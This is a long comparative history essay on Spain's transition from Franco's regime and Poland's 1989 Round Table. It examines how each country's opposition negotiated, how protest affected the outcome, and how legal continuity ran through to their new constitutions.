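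*Ruptura pactada* became the new alliance's policy, although its founding manifesto did not use the phrase. Its leaders had concluded that they could not overthrow the regime and would have to negotiate with reformers inside it to bring about the break. They meant to keep up the strikes and demonstrations, share control of the transition, and accept no limits on it in advance. As Muñoz Barrutia stresses, they were not offering to join the government's reform. They also hoped an offer of talks would divide the ministers.

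### Why the negotiations came to nothing

Suárez was much more willing than Arias to meet opposition leaders, which encouraged them to think that bargaining was about to begin, but they could not agree on what to ask him for. The PCE wanted a provisional government of national reconciliation. The PSOE thought the opposition was strong enough to influence the government but not to replace it, and that joining a cabinet under Suárez would mean endorsing both his reform and the monarchy.

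On 9 September 1976, the day before the cabinet approved the reform bill, a minister told Gil Robles that there would be no negotiation before an election because nobody knew how much support the opposition had. Coordinación Democrática replied that nobody had elected the government either. Both were right, but only the government could act without an agreement. Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca describe a regime that had used up its legitimacy but still had the loyalty of its officials and police and still controlled much of the media. The opposition's popular support was wide but vague, and no election had tested it.

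One plan drawn up inside the government would have given the opposition a part in writing the constitution. *El cambio político en la transición española* (Sánchez-Cuenca 2012) describes Herrero de Miñón's proposal that the king call a referendum directly, bypassing the Cortes and the National Council. A royal commission of regime and opposition politicians, including communists, would then have prepared the text. This would have been closer to *ruptura pactada* than anything Suárez did in 1976. But the plan relied on a somewhat strained reading of the Fundamental Laws, and the commission would have been unelected.

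The opposition reduced its demands through the autumn. By 27 November its only precondition for talks was that parties should be free to operate in practice. A few days later it chose a negotiating team, the Commission of Ten, which left out most of the groups to the left of the PCE. It was preparing to discuss an electoral law that would exist only if the December referendum passed, even though it was calling on voters to abstain. Muñoz Barrutia calls this a public confession of weakness.

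Suárez waited until he had won the referendum. Then he refused to talk to the commission's communist member and would discuss only the electoral law. By February 1977 he would not negotiate about that either, and the commission fell apart. Muñoz Barrutia concludes that the negotiated rupture never took place. Sánchez-Cuenca agrees that there was no real negotiation before the election, although the two sides had contacts and did a good deal to anticipate each other's moves.

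### Did the strikes force the reform?

The opposition's weakness at the negotiating table does not show that its supporters achieved nothing on the streets. García Calavia (2008), in *Las huelgas laborales en el Estado español (1976-2005)*, took these figures from the Labour Ministry's yearbooks:

| Year | Strikes | Participants | Working days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,568 | 3.6 million | 13.8 million |
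| 1977 | 1,194 | 3.0 million | 16.6 million |
| 1978 | 1,128 | 3.9 million | 11.6 million |
| 1979 | 2,680 | 5.7 million | 18.9 million |

The strike figures are approximate. Officials did not count strikes of an hour or less, employers did not have to report the numbers, and an undemocratic government has reasons to play strikes down. Even so, Vega García and González Pérez consider the 1976 totals higher than those of any year since 1936 (*¡A la huelga!*, 2022).

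Much of this activity was illegal. A decree of May 1975 had allowed some strikes under narrow conditions, but political strikes and strikes in support of other workers remained illegal. Independent unions were illegal until April 1977, and marches needed official permission. It was illegal to belong to a party until July 1976, or to the PCE until April 1977. The opposition alliances were also illegal, even while ministers were talking to their leaders.

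The ban made wage disputes political. When police arrested strikers or employers dismissed them, their colleagues stayed on strike until they were released or reinstated. On 3 March 1976, police in the Basque city of Vitoria killed five people during a strike and wounded about a hundred with gunfire. Another person died in the general strike that followed across the Basque Country. Fraga, who was responsible for public order, later compared the strike movements in Vitoria and the Catalan town of Sabadell to the Petrograd soviets of 1917.

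Vega García and González Pérez argue that pressure from below was decisive. To end the disputes, the government and employers needed union representatives whom the workers would follow, but the official union could not supply them. Legalising the real unions meant accepting the rights to strike, to meet and to speak freely, which are a large part of democracy. Refusing would probably have led to more bloodshed than a new king with little support could risk. Research by González on Spanish employers fits this argument. Employers were asking for a regulated right to strike and settling disputes outside the official channels, so even a group that the regime had protected was no longer relying on its labour institutions.

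Sánchez-Cuenca is more sceptical. He and Paloma Aguilar compiled a monthly series of strike activity and a database of almost 2,000 demonstrations. He concludes that by mid-March 1976 the regime believed it could keep control of the streets. In his view, protest set reformers against hardliners and made some reform unavoidable, but could not bring about *ruptura*, largely because most Spaniards were moderate and cautious.

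The general strike of 12 November 1976 supports him. The union alliance that called it claimed two million strikers, and the government admitted to half a million. The press report *La jornada de huelga transcurrió sin incidentes graves* gives two figures for Madrid, 300,000 and 57,450, and describes life in the city as practically normal. The strike won no changes to the reform bill before the Cortes began debating it four days later. The table also shows that strikes peaked in 1979, after the dictatorship had ended, so inflation and the end of the long economic boom must also explain part of the 1976 wave.

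The strikes probably made it too damaging for the government to change nothing, but they did not determine what it would do instead. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks Arias might have reached a deal with the Cortes on a much narrower system, with the opposition at its margins. He admits it is hard to know whether the opposition could have wrecked such a deal.

### The Communist Party becomes legal

Protest had a clearer effect on the fate of the PCE. In July 1976 the Cortes tried to exclude the party through a Penal Code ban on associations that were subject to "international discipline" and aimed to set up a totalitarian system. A committee proposed different wording because it thought "totalitarian" was too confused a term for criminal law, and its spokesman assured members that the code would still exclude the communists. The chamber kept the original wording, rejecting the committee's version by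 240 votes to 200, with 49 abstentions. Neither version named the PCE, and the spokesman had pointed out that a party could change its name.

On 24 January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a labour lawyers' office on Atocha street in Madrid. The victims had links to the PCE and to Comisiones Obreras, the largest of the illegal unions. Huge crowds attended the funeral, and the party kept them calm. Vega García and González Pérez argue that reform without the communists was no longer workable after this, because the party had shown it could both mobilise people and restrain them. On 27 February Suárez secretly met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, whom the police had arrested in Madrid two months earlier.

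The legal route was awkward:

1. The law of June 1976 required parties to obtain the government's authorisation, which most of the opposition refused to request. A decree-law of February 1977 replaced this with simple registration. If the interior ministry suspected that a party was criminal under the Penal Code, it had to refer the case to the Supreme Court.
2. The PCE submitted its statutes on 11 February, and the ministry referred them to the court.
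3. On 1 April the court sent the papers back, holding that it had no jurisdiction to decide.
4. The government asked the state prosecutors for an opinion. On 9 April, Easter Saturday, they reported that nothing in the statutes made the party criminal, and the ministry registered it that day.

Fraga called this a coup d'état that had turned reform into rupture, although he had told the *New York Times* the previous June that the party would have to become legal eventually. He had a reasonable objection, because the decree-law had given the decision to a court, and when the court declined it, the government obtained an answer from prosecutors whose chief it had appointed. The prosecutors examined statutes that the party had written with registration in mind, whereas the Penal Code was about a party's real aims. But the party had publicly broken with Moscow over the invasion of Czechoslovakia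 in 1968, so "international discipline" would have been difficult to prove, and a government that cannot show that a party is criminal has little ground for refusing to register it. The registration was legally defensible, but the government clearly knew which answer it wanted.

Admiral Pita da Veiga, who had accepted the reform in November with a clear conscience, resigned as navy minister. The army's senior council declared that the units felt general revulsion at the decision, but that the council accepted it out of discipline. Within a week the PCE accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

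This was the closest Spain came to a negotiated rupture before the election, and it happened earlier than the government's side had planned. In April 1976 *Newsweek* had reported that the king would not oppose a legal PCE once Spain had a firm democratic structure, which suggests a date after the first election. A text on the website of Viento Sur, a radical-left magazine, counts legalisation before the election among the concessions that mass action extracted beyond the original plan. That seems right, at least about the timing.

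### The election of 1977 and the Constitution of 1978

Even the election date depended on Franco's institutions. Voters had last chosen members of his Cortes in 1971, and the regime had extended that chamber's term twice, the second time to 16 June 1977. Spain voted on 15 June, the day before the term was due to end. The government had issued the electoral rules by decree. Several republican and far-left parties were still illegal, so their candidates had to stand under other labels.

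The Unión de Centro Democrático (UCD), a coalition that Suárez had joined only weeks before, won about 34 per cent of the vote and 165 of the 350 seats in the Congress. The PSOE won 29 per cent and 118 seats, and the PCE 9 per cent and 20 seats. If the smaller socialist list is counted with the left and Fraga's Alianza Popular with the right, each side had about 43 per cent. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks this near-tie, which those in power had not expected, produced the consensus for which the Spanish transition became famous. Neither side could safely write a constitution alone, and each needed the other to deal with the economy. In October 1977 the main parties signed the Moncloa Pacts, in which the PCE supported wage restraint a year and a half after it had tried to build a national strike.

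Nobody had convened this parliament as a constituent assembly, and neither the Law for Political Reform nor the decree calling the election used the term. The king had also appointed 41 of its senators. But Article 3 of the law allowed the parliament to change any constitutional rule, and it used that power at once. Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca describe it as constituent de facto. Alcón Yustas, in *El diseño del sistema electoral español durante la Transición*, similarly argues that it became constituent because its task was to write the constitution.

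Seven deputies prepared the draft. Three came from the UCD, including Herrero de Miñón, and the others were a socialist, a communist, a Catalan nationalist and Fraga. None was a Basque nationalist, and the largest Basque party later urged its voters to abstain. On 31 October 1978 the Congress approved the Constitution by 325 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions, and the Senate by 226 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In the referendum of 6 December about 88 per cent of voters approved it, on a turnout of 67 per cent. The king sanctioned the text on 27 December, and it took effect two days later. The majorities and the referendum met the requirements of Article 3 of the Law for Political Reform.

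The Constitution ends with a clause that repeals the 1977 Law for Political Reform by name, along with all seven of Franco's Fundamental Laws "in so far as" that law had not already repealed them. This condition makes the clause work whether or not the 1977 law had already repealed the Movement's principles, a question on which the reformers had kept quiet in 1976. If it had, Franco's own parliament and the voters had ended them; otherwise, the principles remained formally in force beside an elected parliament until the end of 1978. Repealing the law that made the Constitution possible does not break legal continuity, because repeal does not undo what people have validly done under a law.

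Sánchez-Cuenca points out that constitutional change was unusually easy between the 1976 Law for Political Reform and the 1978 Constitution, because Article 3 of the 1976 law had dropped Franco's two-thirds requirement. The Constitution then set a threshold far above Franco's for changing its most important parts, including the monarchy. Such changes require two-thirds of both chambers, a new election, two-thirds of both new chambers, and a referendum. No clause is unalterable, but removing the monarchy became much harder than approving it had been.

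### Reform, rupture or something else

How to describe all this depends partly on what one looks at.

| Institution | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Monarchy | Juan Carlos remained king, but lost his power to govern |
| Judges | They kept their posts; the government abolished the special court for political offences in January 1977 |
| Police | Most officers stayed, including many from the political police, which changed its name |
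| Army | The officer corps stayed, without a purge |
| The Movement | The government dissolved it in April 1977 and moved its staff into the civil service |
| Official union | Compulsory membership ended in June 1977 |
| Franco's Cortes | An elected parliament took its place in 1977 |
| Fundamental Laws | The last of them lapsed in December 1978 |

Alcón Yustas presents the transition as a reform led from inside the system with the opposition's collaboration. The best evidence is that the government never lost control of the state. It decided the timetable, wrote the election rules and chose which parties to legalise. It also protected the monarchy from a separate vote. Suárez told the journalist Victoria Prego in a 1995 interview, which Spanish television broadcast only in 2016, that polls had shown the monarchy losing a referendum. He had put the king into the Law for Political Reform so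 that he could say the people had voted for the king.

This reading explains the upper half of the table well but the rest poorly. In early 1976 Arias's government liked to say that one reforms only what one wants to preserve. By that standard, "reform" is an odd word for a process that did away with the regime's parliament, single party, union and entire constitution.

Some of Franco's generals thought the reform was a rupture. Fernando de Santiago, the deputy prime minister for defence, resigned in September 1976, giving as his reason a plan to end the official union. In a 1989 interview he said he had been very critical of the reform because it was in fact a break with the regime. The Junta's 1974 declaration also supports this view, since most of its twelve demands were law by the end of 1978. But Spaniards did not get a provisional government or a separate vote on the monarchy, the demands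 that would have broken legal continuity. The Constitution also made the armed forces responsible for protecting Spain's territorial integrity and constitutional order, not only for external defence.

Franco's judges, police and officers kept their posts. The revolutionary left had asked for their removal, so by its standard there was no rupture. The Junta had not, so their survival counts less heavily against calling this a rupture than it seems to.

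"Negotiated rupture", the reading that Linz and Stepan made famous, describes the writing of the Constitution much better than the way out of the dictatorship. The parties negotiated the Constitution, and a communist and a former Francoist minister sat on the same drafting panel. The exchange in which the PCE gained legal status and accepted the monarchy is a smaller example of negotiation. But Suárez got the Law for Political Reform through, dissolved the Movement and wrote the electoral rules without the opposition's agreement. Contreras Casado and Cebrián Zazurca argue that both sides would have to negotiate sooner or later because neither could impose its plan. This overstates the opposition's strength before the election, when Suárez did impose most of his plan.

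Critics on the left have stressed that the same people stayed in charge. Suárez and many other UCD politicians had held posts under Franco. The strongest evidence comes from the army. In 1976 a military court convicted members of a clandestine group of democratic officers, the Unión Militar Democrática, and expelled most of them from the service. Even the 1977 amnesty did not restore their careers, and no law let them return until 1986. Continuity was weaker in elected office. In October 1982 the PSOE, which had been illegal less than six years earlier, won an absolute majority, and the UCD collapsed.

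### The coup attempt of 23 February 1981

Defenders of the Spanish method often argue that it kept the army obedient. Officers had sworn loyalty to Franco's laws, they say, and a reform that followed those laws gave them no excuse to intervene. The generals' conduct in 1976 and 1977 mostly supports this argument. When Suárez explained his bill to them, they asked only for guarantees about the unity of Spain. They intensely disliked the legalisation of the PCE but did nothing to stop it.

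Not all officers reasoned this way, as de Santiago's resignation had already shown. In November 1978, weeks before the constitutional referendum, the authorities uncovered a plan to seize the cabinet. One of its leaders was Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, a militarised police force. A military court sentenced him to seven months in prison, and he stayed in the service.

On the evening of 23 February 1981, Tejero entered the Congress with about 200 civil guards and took the deputies hostage while they were voting on a new prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. Every constitutional change since 1976 had gone through the prescribed votes, and the vote Tejero interrupted followed the Constitution, but this legal continuity had clearly not removed the will to rebel.

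One of the plotters wanted the coup to have a legal form too. General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the king's household staff, went to the Congress that night to propose a multiparty government under his own leadership, which the captive deputies would have to approve. Tejero wanted a military government, and when he heard that Armada's would include socialists and communists, he refused to let him address the deputies.

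The coup failed mainly because King Juan Carlos opposed it. Several regional commanders hesitated for hours. The king ordered them to uphold constitutional order within existing law, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to announce this. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday. Some writers have accused the king of encouraging Armada beforehand, which he always denied, but his orders that night are not in doubt.

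The officers had several reasons to obey the king. He was commander-in-chief under the Constitution and had held supreme command under Franco's laws before it. Franco had picked him, and in his political testament had asked Spaniards to give the new king the same loyalty they had given Franco. Legal continuity helped indirectly by keeping in command a man whom Francoist officers felt bound to follow.

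They may have felt bound to obey the king rather than the law. General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, had kept his troops in barracks that night. Alberto Oliart, who became defence minister a few days later, recalled that the general introduced himself as a Francoist. The general said that Franco had told him to obey his successor, and that the king had told him to stop the coup. He said he would have stormed the Cortes if the king had ordered that instead. Under the Junta's plan of 1974, a provisional government would have had to give such orders while the future of the monarchy was still undecided, and it is doubtful that Quintana Lacaci would have felt the same duty to obey it.

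## Poland 1989: the Round Table and the constitution it amended

In 1989 Poland's opposition negotiated the end of the dictatorship before any election, which Spain's opposition had wanted to do but could not. Its main organisation, Solidarity, was still illegal when the talks began. Solidarity had existed legally for sixteen months when General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, and the government banned it the following year. By the autumn of 1988 Jaruzelski's interior minister and Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, were discussing how to make the union legal again.

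### Why the government talked to a banned union

The economy was in crisis, and the ruling Polish United Workers' Party did not want to take the blame alone for serious reform, which was bound to hurt ordinary Poles. Codogni (2019), in *The Polish Round Table. A bird’s-eye view*, writes that the authorities hoped to move the burden of government on to the opposition, which would lose influence as people came to associate it with painful measures. They also feared that voters, tired of meaningless elections, might refuse to vote. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union made experiments less risky, and the Catholic Church, which both sides respected, kept calling for dialogue.

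Two waves of strikes, in April and May 1988 and again in August and September, were the immediate cause of the negotiations. According to Codogni, Solidarity's leaders saw little threat to the system in the strikes, because few of their members had joined in and they expected little more support in the factories. The government saw the start of something larger. Most of the strike leaders were too young to have taken part in the events of 1980, and ministers feared that these younger leaders would push aside the older opposition, whom the government at least found predictable. So Solidarity did not control the strikes that helped to start the negotiations, and the strikes influenced the government mainly because of what it thought would follow.

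The ideas of a presidency and a second chamber of parliament both came up on the government's side before the talks. Sokolewicz (1988), in *The April 1989 Change of the Constitution*, notes that a Central Committee resolution in the summer of 1988 mentioned them as matters "to be considered". The commentary is dated 1988 because the journal issue came out well after its nominal date.

Wałęsa met the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, at the end of August, and preliminary talks went on until January. During these months the two sides agreed that Solidarity would become legal again and in return would take part in an election that was not fully free. Many communists disliked this, and in January 1989 Jaruzelski and several colleagues had to threaten to resign before the party's Central Committee would accept the return of independent unions.

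### Three tables and a villa

The Round Table opened in Warsaw on 6 February 1989 and closed on 5 April. Almost 600 people took part. They worked at three main tables, which covered political reform, trade unions, and the economy and social policy, and at ten sub-tables for narrower subjects. The agreements ran to almost 200 pages, according to the website Polish History. Negotiators discussed the delivery of medicines to villages and the transport of toxic waste, but never foreign policy or security.

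The full Round Table met only a few times. Garlicki and Garlicka, in *Constitution Making, Peace Building, and National Reconciliation*, explain that committees and working groups did most of the work, while the leaders of the two camps made the most important decisions. When negotiators could not agree, a small group from each side met privately, with Church representatives present, at an interior ministry villa in Magdalenka, a village outside Warsaw. Some of the preliminary talks had also taken place there.

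Solidarity's leaders entered the talks caring much more about a free union than about seats in parliament, and they saw the election as a concession they had to make to get the union. They changed their minds once the government agreed to a freely elected Senate. Under the final agreement, the opposition could compete for 35 per cent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house, and for every seat in the new Senate. The two chambers together would elect a president, and both sides assumed it would be Jaruzelski. The next election, four years later, would be completely free.

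The government expected to use the four years to pass unpopular reforms with the opposition's help, and Solidarity expected to spend them preparing for 1993.

### The old Sejm enacts the agreement

The agreement of 5 April had no legal force until it was enacted by the Sejm, which had been elected in 1985 in a vote the party controlled. Under the constitution of 1952, an amendment needed two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, with at least half of the deputies present. No clause was unalterable, so Polish hardliners could not use the argument that Blas Piñar had used in Madrid. The procedure was also familiar, as Siemieński (1989), in *Kwietniowa nowela konstytucyjna 1989 roku*, counts the April law as the sixteenth act to amend that constitution.

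The Sejm began work on the amendment while the Round Table was still arguing about its contents. The Council of State, a committee that acted as a collective head of state, submitted a bill, and the deputies gave it a first reading on 22 March. The Council then kept correcting the bill at the negotiators' suggestion. By the second reading, on 7 April, the corrections amounted to an entirely new draft, which the deputies passed the same day. The Socio-Economic Council, an advisory body, refused to give an opinion on the draft because of the haste, and some deputies complained too. Sokolewicz reports the view that the Sejm had merely "ratified" the Round Table's decisions, and Garlicki and Garlicka agree that the deputies' role was limited to voting for what they received.

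On the same day the deputies passed two election laws and new laws on associations and trade unions. They also voted to end their own term on 3 June, several months early.

The amending act, the Sejm's *o zmianie Konstytucji Polskiej Rzeczypospolitej Ludowej* (1989), created the Senate and the presidency. Garlicki and Garlicka describe the presidency as an office strengthened at the expense of a parliament that the party no longer thought reliable. The president served a six-year term, commanded the armed forces and proposed the prime minister. He could veto laws and declare a state of emergency for up to three months. Article 32 also made him the guardian of Poland's political and military alliances, which meant the alliance with Moscow. Article 30 allowed him to dissolve the Sejm if it passed a law that prevented him from carrying out this duty.

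Some communists and members of the allied peasant party objected to restoring the Senate because Poles had voted to abolish it in a 1946 referendum. Sokolewicz replied that no law had made that vote binding, that two new generations had grown up since, and that historians doubted the official result, which the communists had in fact falsified.

Neither the amendment nor the election law contained the 65 per cent quota. Article 39 of the election law, which the Sejm (1989) passed in the same sitting, required the Council of State to divide up the seats in each district "on the basis of" the agreement reached at the Round Table. Article 97 also relied on the agreement to regulate candidates' access to state media. The agreement was not a source of law, but readers had to consult it to know what these articles required. This was an awkward way to write a statute, but it did not break legal continuity,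 because the deputies had the authority to refer to an outside document.

### What 65 per cent was worth

The government's coalition was allotted 299 of the Sejm's 460 seats, or 65 per cent. Besides the communists, it included the United Peasant Party, the Democratic Party and three small Christian groups, all of which had followed the communists for decades. In April the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported how the Council of State had divided the 425 district seats: 157 for the communists, 91 for the two allied parties, 16 for the Christian groups and 161 open to the opposition and people without a party. The other 35 seats belonged to a national list of prominent coalition figures, which brought the communists' total to 173, the allied parties' to 103 and the Christian groups' to 23.

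The amendment set all of the following thresholds except the last, which came from the old amendment rule. The figures assume that every member votes.

| Decision | Votes needed | Coalition's position with 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary law in the Sejm | 231 of 460 | 68 to spare |
| Elect the president (both chambers together) | 281 of 560 | 18 to spare |
| Reject the Senate's changes or its rejection of a law | 307 of 460 | 8 short |
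| Override a presidential veto | 307 of 460 | 8 short |
| Amend the constitution | 307 of 460 | 8 short |

The coalition could therefore pass laws in the Sejm and elect its president even if the opposition won all 100 Senate seats, but it could not overrule a hostile Senate. The government's original draft had set the majority for overruling the Senate at eleven-twentieths, or 253 votes, which the coalition would have had easily. The dispute over this majority stalled the Round Table at one stage before the negotiators settled on two-thirds. The coalition's 65 per cent of Sejm seats fell slightly short of that, as Sokolewicz observes. Neither camp could now change the constitution alone, and the opposition could block any ordinary law except the budget if it won the Senate and voted together in the Sejm.

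The opposition also had to attend votes to deny the coalition a two-thirds majority. The rule required two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least half of the deputies present, so the number needed fell below 307 when deputies were absent. If the whole coalition voted together, the absence of twelve opposition deputies was enough to give it two-thirds.

The quota also had a weakness that nobody seems to have worried about in April. It guaranteed a majority to the coalition but not to the Communist Party, whose share of Sejm seats would fall from 53 per cent to under 38 per cent. The communists would need 58 votes from their allies to pass anything against Solidarity, but this looked safe because the allies had obeyed them for forty years.

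### The election of 4 June

The Council of State (Rada Państwa, 1989) called the election for 4 June. Komaniecka-Łyp (2022) explains in *Klęska komuny i triumf „Solidarności”* that the authorities counted on the early date to catch the opposition unprepared. The Senate was also designed to help the authorities. Each of the 49 provinces elected two senators, except Warsaw and Katowice, which elected three each. This favoured rural areas, where the government expected people to vote more obediently.

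Voters received a separate ballot paper for each seat in their district, including the reserved seats, and crossed out the names they did not want. A candidate needed more than half of the valid votes. If nobody reached that, the two leading candidates went into a second round two weeks later. The national list had 35 candidates for 35 seats, so nobody could lose to a rival, but each candidate still needed more than half of the valid votes. The law did not provide for a second round or a by-election if one of them fell short.

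In the first round, Solidarity's candidates won 160 of the 161 Sejm seats open to them and 92 seats in the Senate, according to Przystanek Historia's *Wybory kontraktowe 89*. Only three of the coalition's candidates won a district seat outright, and 33 of the 35 candidates on the national list failed. After the second round, on 18 June, Solidarity held all 161 contested seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate.

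Dudek (2010) writes in *Zmierzch dyktatury. Polska lat 1986–1989 w świetle dokumentów* that the first round of the election surprised both the party and Solidarity. Turnout was only 62.7 per cent for the most important vote in four decades, but those who voted crossed out the country's leaders by name.

### Changing the rules between the rounds

The defeat of the national list left 33 seats empty. According to Rakowski (2019), in *Najszybsze wybory w najnowszej historii Polski*, the election law did not say how to fill them. Government and opposition representatives agreed on a solution, and on 12 June the Council of State issued a decree and a resolution that created 33 new district seats reserved for the government's candidates. Voters had five days between the publication of the new law and the second round.

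Parliament could not make the change because the old Sejm's term had ended on 3 June. The April amendment had abolished decrees with the force of a statute, but its Article 3 let the Council of State keep its old powers, including the power to issue such decrees, until a president took office. This gave the decree a legal basis, but a thin one. The old constitution had granted the power for intervals between sessions of the Sejm, and in June 1989 there was no Sejm. The Council had already exceeded this power in December 1981, when it imposed martial law by decree while the Sejm was in session.

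There was a respectable argument for filling the seats, since the constitution required a Sejm of 460 deputies and the election rules could fill only 427. It is harder to defend reserving the new seats for the side that had just lost them. People who crossed out the national list had voted under rules by which a rejected candidate was not elected, and the decree gave the coalition another attempt at the same seats. This was the main complaint of the Confederation for an Independent Poland (KPN), an opposition party that had stayed outside the agreement. In its leaflet *Głosujemy na Solidarność, pozostali niech wybiorą się sami*, issued between the rounds, KPN said its attitude to the second round would depend on whether the authorities respected the decision of 4 June.

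Solidarity's leaders accepted the change because they thought the April agreement bound them too, and because the communists still controlled the army and the police. Wałęsa even asked voters to choose the better candidates on the government's side, but turnout on 18 June was only 25.3 per cent, according to *Wybory parlamentarne 1989* (2018). The KPN had called for a boycott wherever no Solidarity candidate was standing, but most people who stayed at home probably just saw no reason to help the coalition fill its quota.

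The new Sejm, which included 33 deputies who owed their seats to the decree, considered it on 5 July. In its resolution, the Sejm (1989) said that changing the election law during an election set a precedent that raised serious doubts, whatever the change contained, and expressed its conviction that nothing similar would happen again. It then approved the decree on the grounds that the Council of State had followed the Round Table's decisions and formally complied with Article 3.

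The decree was the weakest point in Poland's legal continuity. It altered the result of a public vote, which Fernández-Miranda had not done when he changed the procedure of the Spanish Cortes while the chamber was using it. Rakowski finds the doubts about the decree's legality serious. It was probably valid, since a body with the power to issue decrees issued it and the next parliament approved it, but it shows how little protection formal validity can give voters.

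The 33 seats mattered most for the presidency. If they had stayed empty, the coalition would still have had a comfortable majority in the Sejm, with 266 of 427 seats. In the joint vote for president, it would have had 266 of 527 votes, two more than the 264 it needed. The decree raised that margin to eighteen.

### A communist president and a Solidarity prime minister

The coalition's margin of eighteen votes did not make Jaruzelski's election safe. By July some deputies from the allied parties no longer wanted to vote for him, and about thirty members of the coalition failed to support him on 19 July, when he was the only candidate. He received 270 of the 537 valid votes, one more than he needed, with 233 against and 34 abstentions.

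Jaruzelski owed his election as president partly to Solidarity. Its leaders had decided that Poland should keep its side of the bargain while the Soviet Union was watching, and a few of them acted to ensure that it did. Several Solidarity members stayed away, and seven cast invalid votes. If those seven had voted against him, he would have needed 273 of 544 valid votes and would have lost. The June decree may have been just as important. Assuming that all 33 holders of the new seats cast valid votes, he would have lost without those seats if at least 18 of the holders voted for him, which is very likely.

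The next guarantee failed within weeks. On 3 July Adam Michnik had proposed a division of power in a newspaper article titled "Your president, our prime minister". Jaruzelski instead nominated Kiszczak as prime minister, and the Sejm appointed him on 2 August, but Kiszczak could not form a cabinet. Wałęsa offered the United Peasant Party and the Democratic Party a coalition with Solidarity, and they accepted. Together the three had 264 seats, 33 more than they needed for a majority.

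The quota reserved seats for the allied parties but did not control how their deputies voted, and these parties had good reasons to change sides. They had just seen voters reject the government's candidates, and the next election would have no reserved seats. Some of their deputies had won in the second round with the support of Solidarity voters, who could vote for every seat in the district.

On 24 August the Sejm elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist and adviser to Solidarity, as prime minister by 378 votes to 4, with 41 abstentions. It approved his cabinet on 12 September. Kiszczak remained interior minister and another communist general remained defence minister, so the party still ran the ministries in charge of the police and the army.

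Jaruzelski could have tried to obstruct this, because under the amendment only he could nominate a prime minister, and he could dissolve the Sejm if it went three months without appointing a government. But the election law with its reserved seats applied only to this one parliament, so a dissolution would probably have brought on the free election that the coalition had arranged to postpone until 1993. He nominated Mazowiecki, and Garlicki and Garlicka record that he never tried to use his special powers during the rest of his time in office.

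### From the constitution of 1952 to the constitution of 1997

For its first months, Mazowiecki's government worked under a constitution that still called Poland a socialist state and the Communist Party its leading political force. The Sejm (1976) had added this wording, and the April amendment had left it in place. Parliament, known in Poland as the "contract Sejm" after the agreement that fixed most of its membership, removed the wording on 29 December 1989.

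The December amendment dropped the preamble and replaced the first two chapters. It made Poland a democratic state ruled by law, with free political parties and protection of private property. It also restored the country's old name, the Republic of Poland, and the crown on the eagle in its coat of arms. According to Garlicki and Garlicka, the April amendment had recorded a compromise, while December's was meant to bring about change. The constitutional court soon began to derive new rights and principles from the clause on the rule of law.

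Solidarity needed communist votes to remove the communist party's leading role from the constitution. Its own deputies, the two allied parties and the Christian groups had 287 seats between them, 20 short of two-thirds in a full chamber. The communists had lost the government by then but could still have blocked the amendment. Many of their deputies voted for it, and the party dissolved itself a month later.

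In *Rewizja czy zmiana konstytucji?*, Bień-Kacała concludes that the Sejm revised the constitution in December 1989, rather than just amending it, because it changed the political system of the state. But the amendment rule did not distinguish a revision from a partial change, so the same two-thirds vote was enough for either.

The later steps followed the same method. When the Sejm (1990) amended the constitution in March 1990 to reform local government, the amending act's first article cited the 1976 text and every change since, including both from 1989. In September 1990 parliament introduced direct presidential elections and shortened Jaruzelski's term. Wałęsa won the presidency in December. The first completely free parliamentary election followed in October 1991, two years earlier than the Round Table had planned.

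Poland took much longer than Spain to write a new constitution. Each chamber set up its own committee in the autumn of 1989, hoping to finish by 3 May 1991, the two-hundredth anniversary of Poland's first constitution. Wiktor Osiatyński, a lawyer who advised on the drafting, recalled that the Senate's committee would at first cooperate only with the freely elected 35 per cent of the Sejm's committee. The quota had kept the contract Sejm legal, but it also gave the senators a reason to deny that it represented the country. The committees produced two incompatible drafts, and nobody had the authority to choose between them.

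The parliament elected in 1991 tried to avoid a repetition. A constitutional law of 23 April 1992 laid down how to make the new constitution:

1. A joint committee of 46 deputies and ten senators would consider drafts from its own members, from the president and from groups of at least 56 members of parliament.
2. The two chambers, sitting together, would need a two-thirds majority to adopt the final text.
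3. The president could propose amendments, which the chambers could accept by an absolute majority before voting on the whole text again.
4. The voters would decide in a referendum, with no minimum turnout.

This replaced the old amendment rule for that one purpose, much as Article 3 of Spain's reform law had replaced Franco's. Meanwhile the government needed clearer rules than those of April 1989, which Jaruzelski's negotiators had designed for him but which Wałęsa was now using. The "Small Constitution" of 17 October 1992 replaced most of them and limited the president's powers, although he kept a strong influence over the army and foreign policy. It formally repealed the constitution of 1952 but left several of its chapters in force, including the principles adopted in December 1989.

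The 1993 election raised a further problem of legitimacy. The successors of the communists and the peasant party won, and several right-wing parties won no seats. The new majority could have written the constitution largely on its own. In April 1994 it changed the procedure so that 500,000 voters could also submit a draft, and the Solidarity union collected almost a million signatures for one. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, who had negotiated for the government at the Round Table, chaired the constitutional committee and later signed the constitution as president.

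The two chambers adopted the text on 2 April 1997. About 53 per cent of voters approved it in May, on a turnout of 43 per cent, and it took effect on 17 October. The preamble to the *Konstytucja Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (1997) dates the nation's recovery of sovereign and democratic control over its fate to 1989. This is a claim about legitimacy, and it is compatible with a chain of legality that runs unbroken through 1989, back through every amendment to the Stalinist constitution of 1952.

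### The charge of an elite bargain

Critics in Poland have attacked the Round Table from the beginning, and Codogni thinks the argument has intensified in recent years. According to one version, which historians call the "black legend", communists and former communists in the opposition staged the talks for the public, signed a secret protocol and divided up state property. More moderate critics say the opposition should not have negotiated with generals who had persecuted it. They argue that the government's willingness to talk proved how weak it was, and that the talks prolonged communist rule. Others regret that Poland had no moment like the storming of the Bastille, when everybody could see that the old order had ended.

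No secret protocol has come to light to support the theory that the Round Table was a conspiracy to share power, and such a pact would be hard to reconcile with the Communists' loss of the government within six months. Communist managers did turn state property into private businesses in those years, but they had started before the Round Table met.

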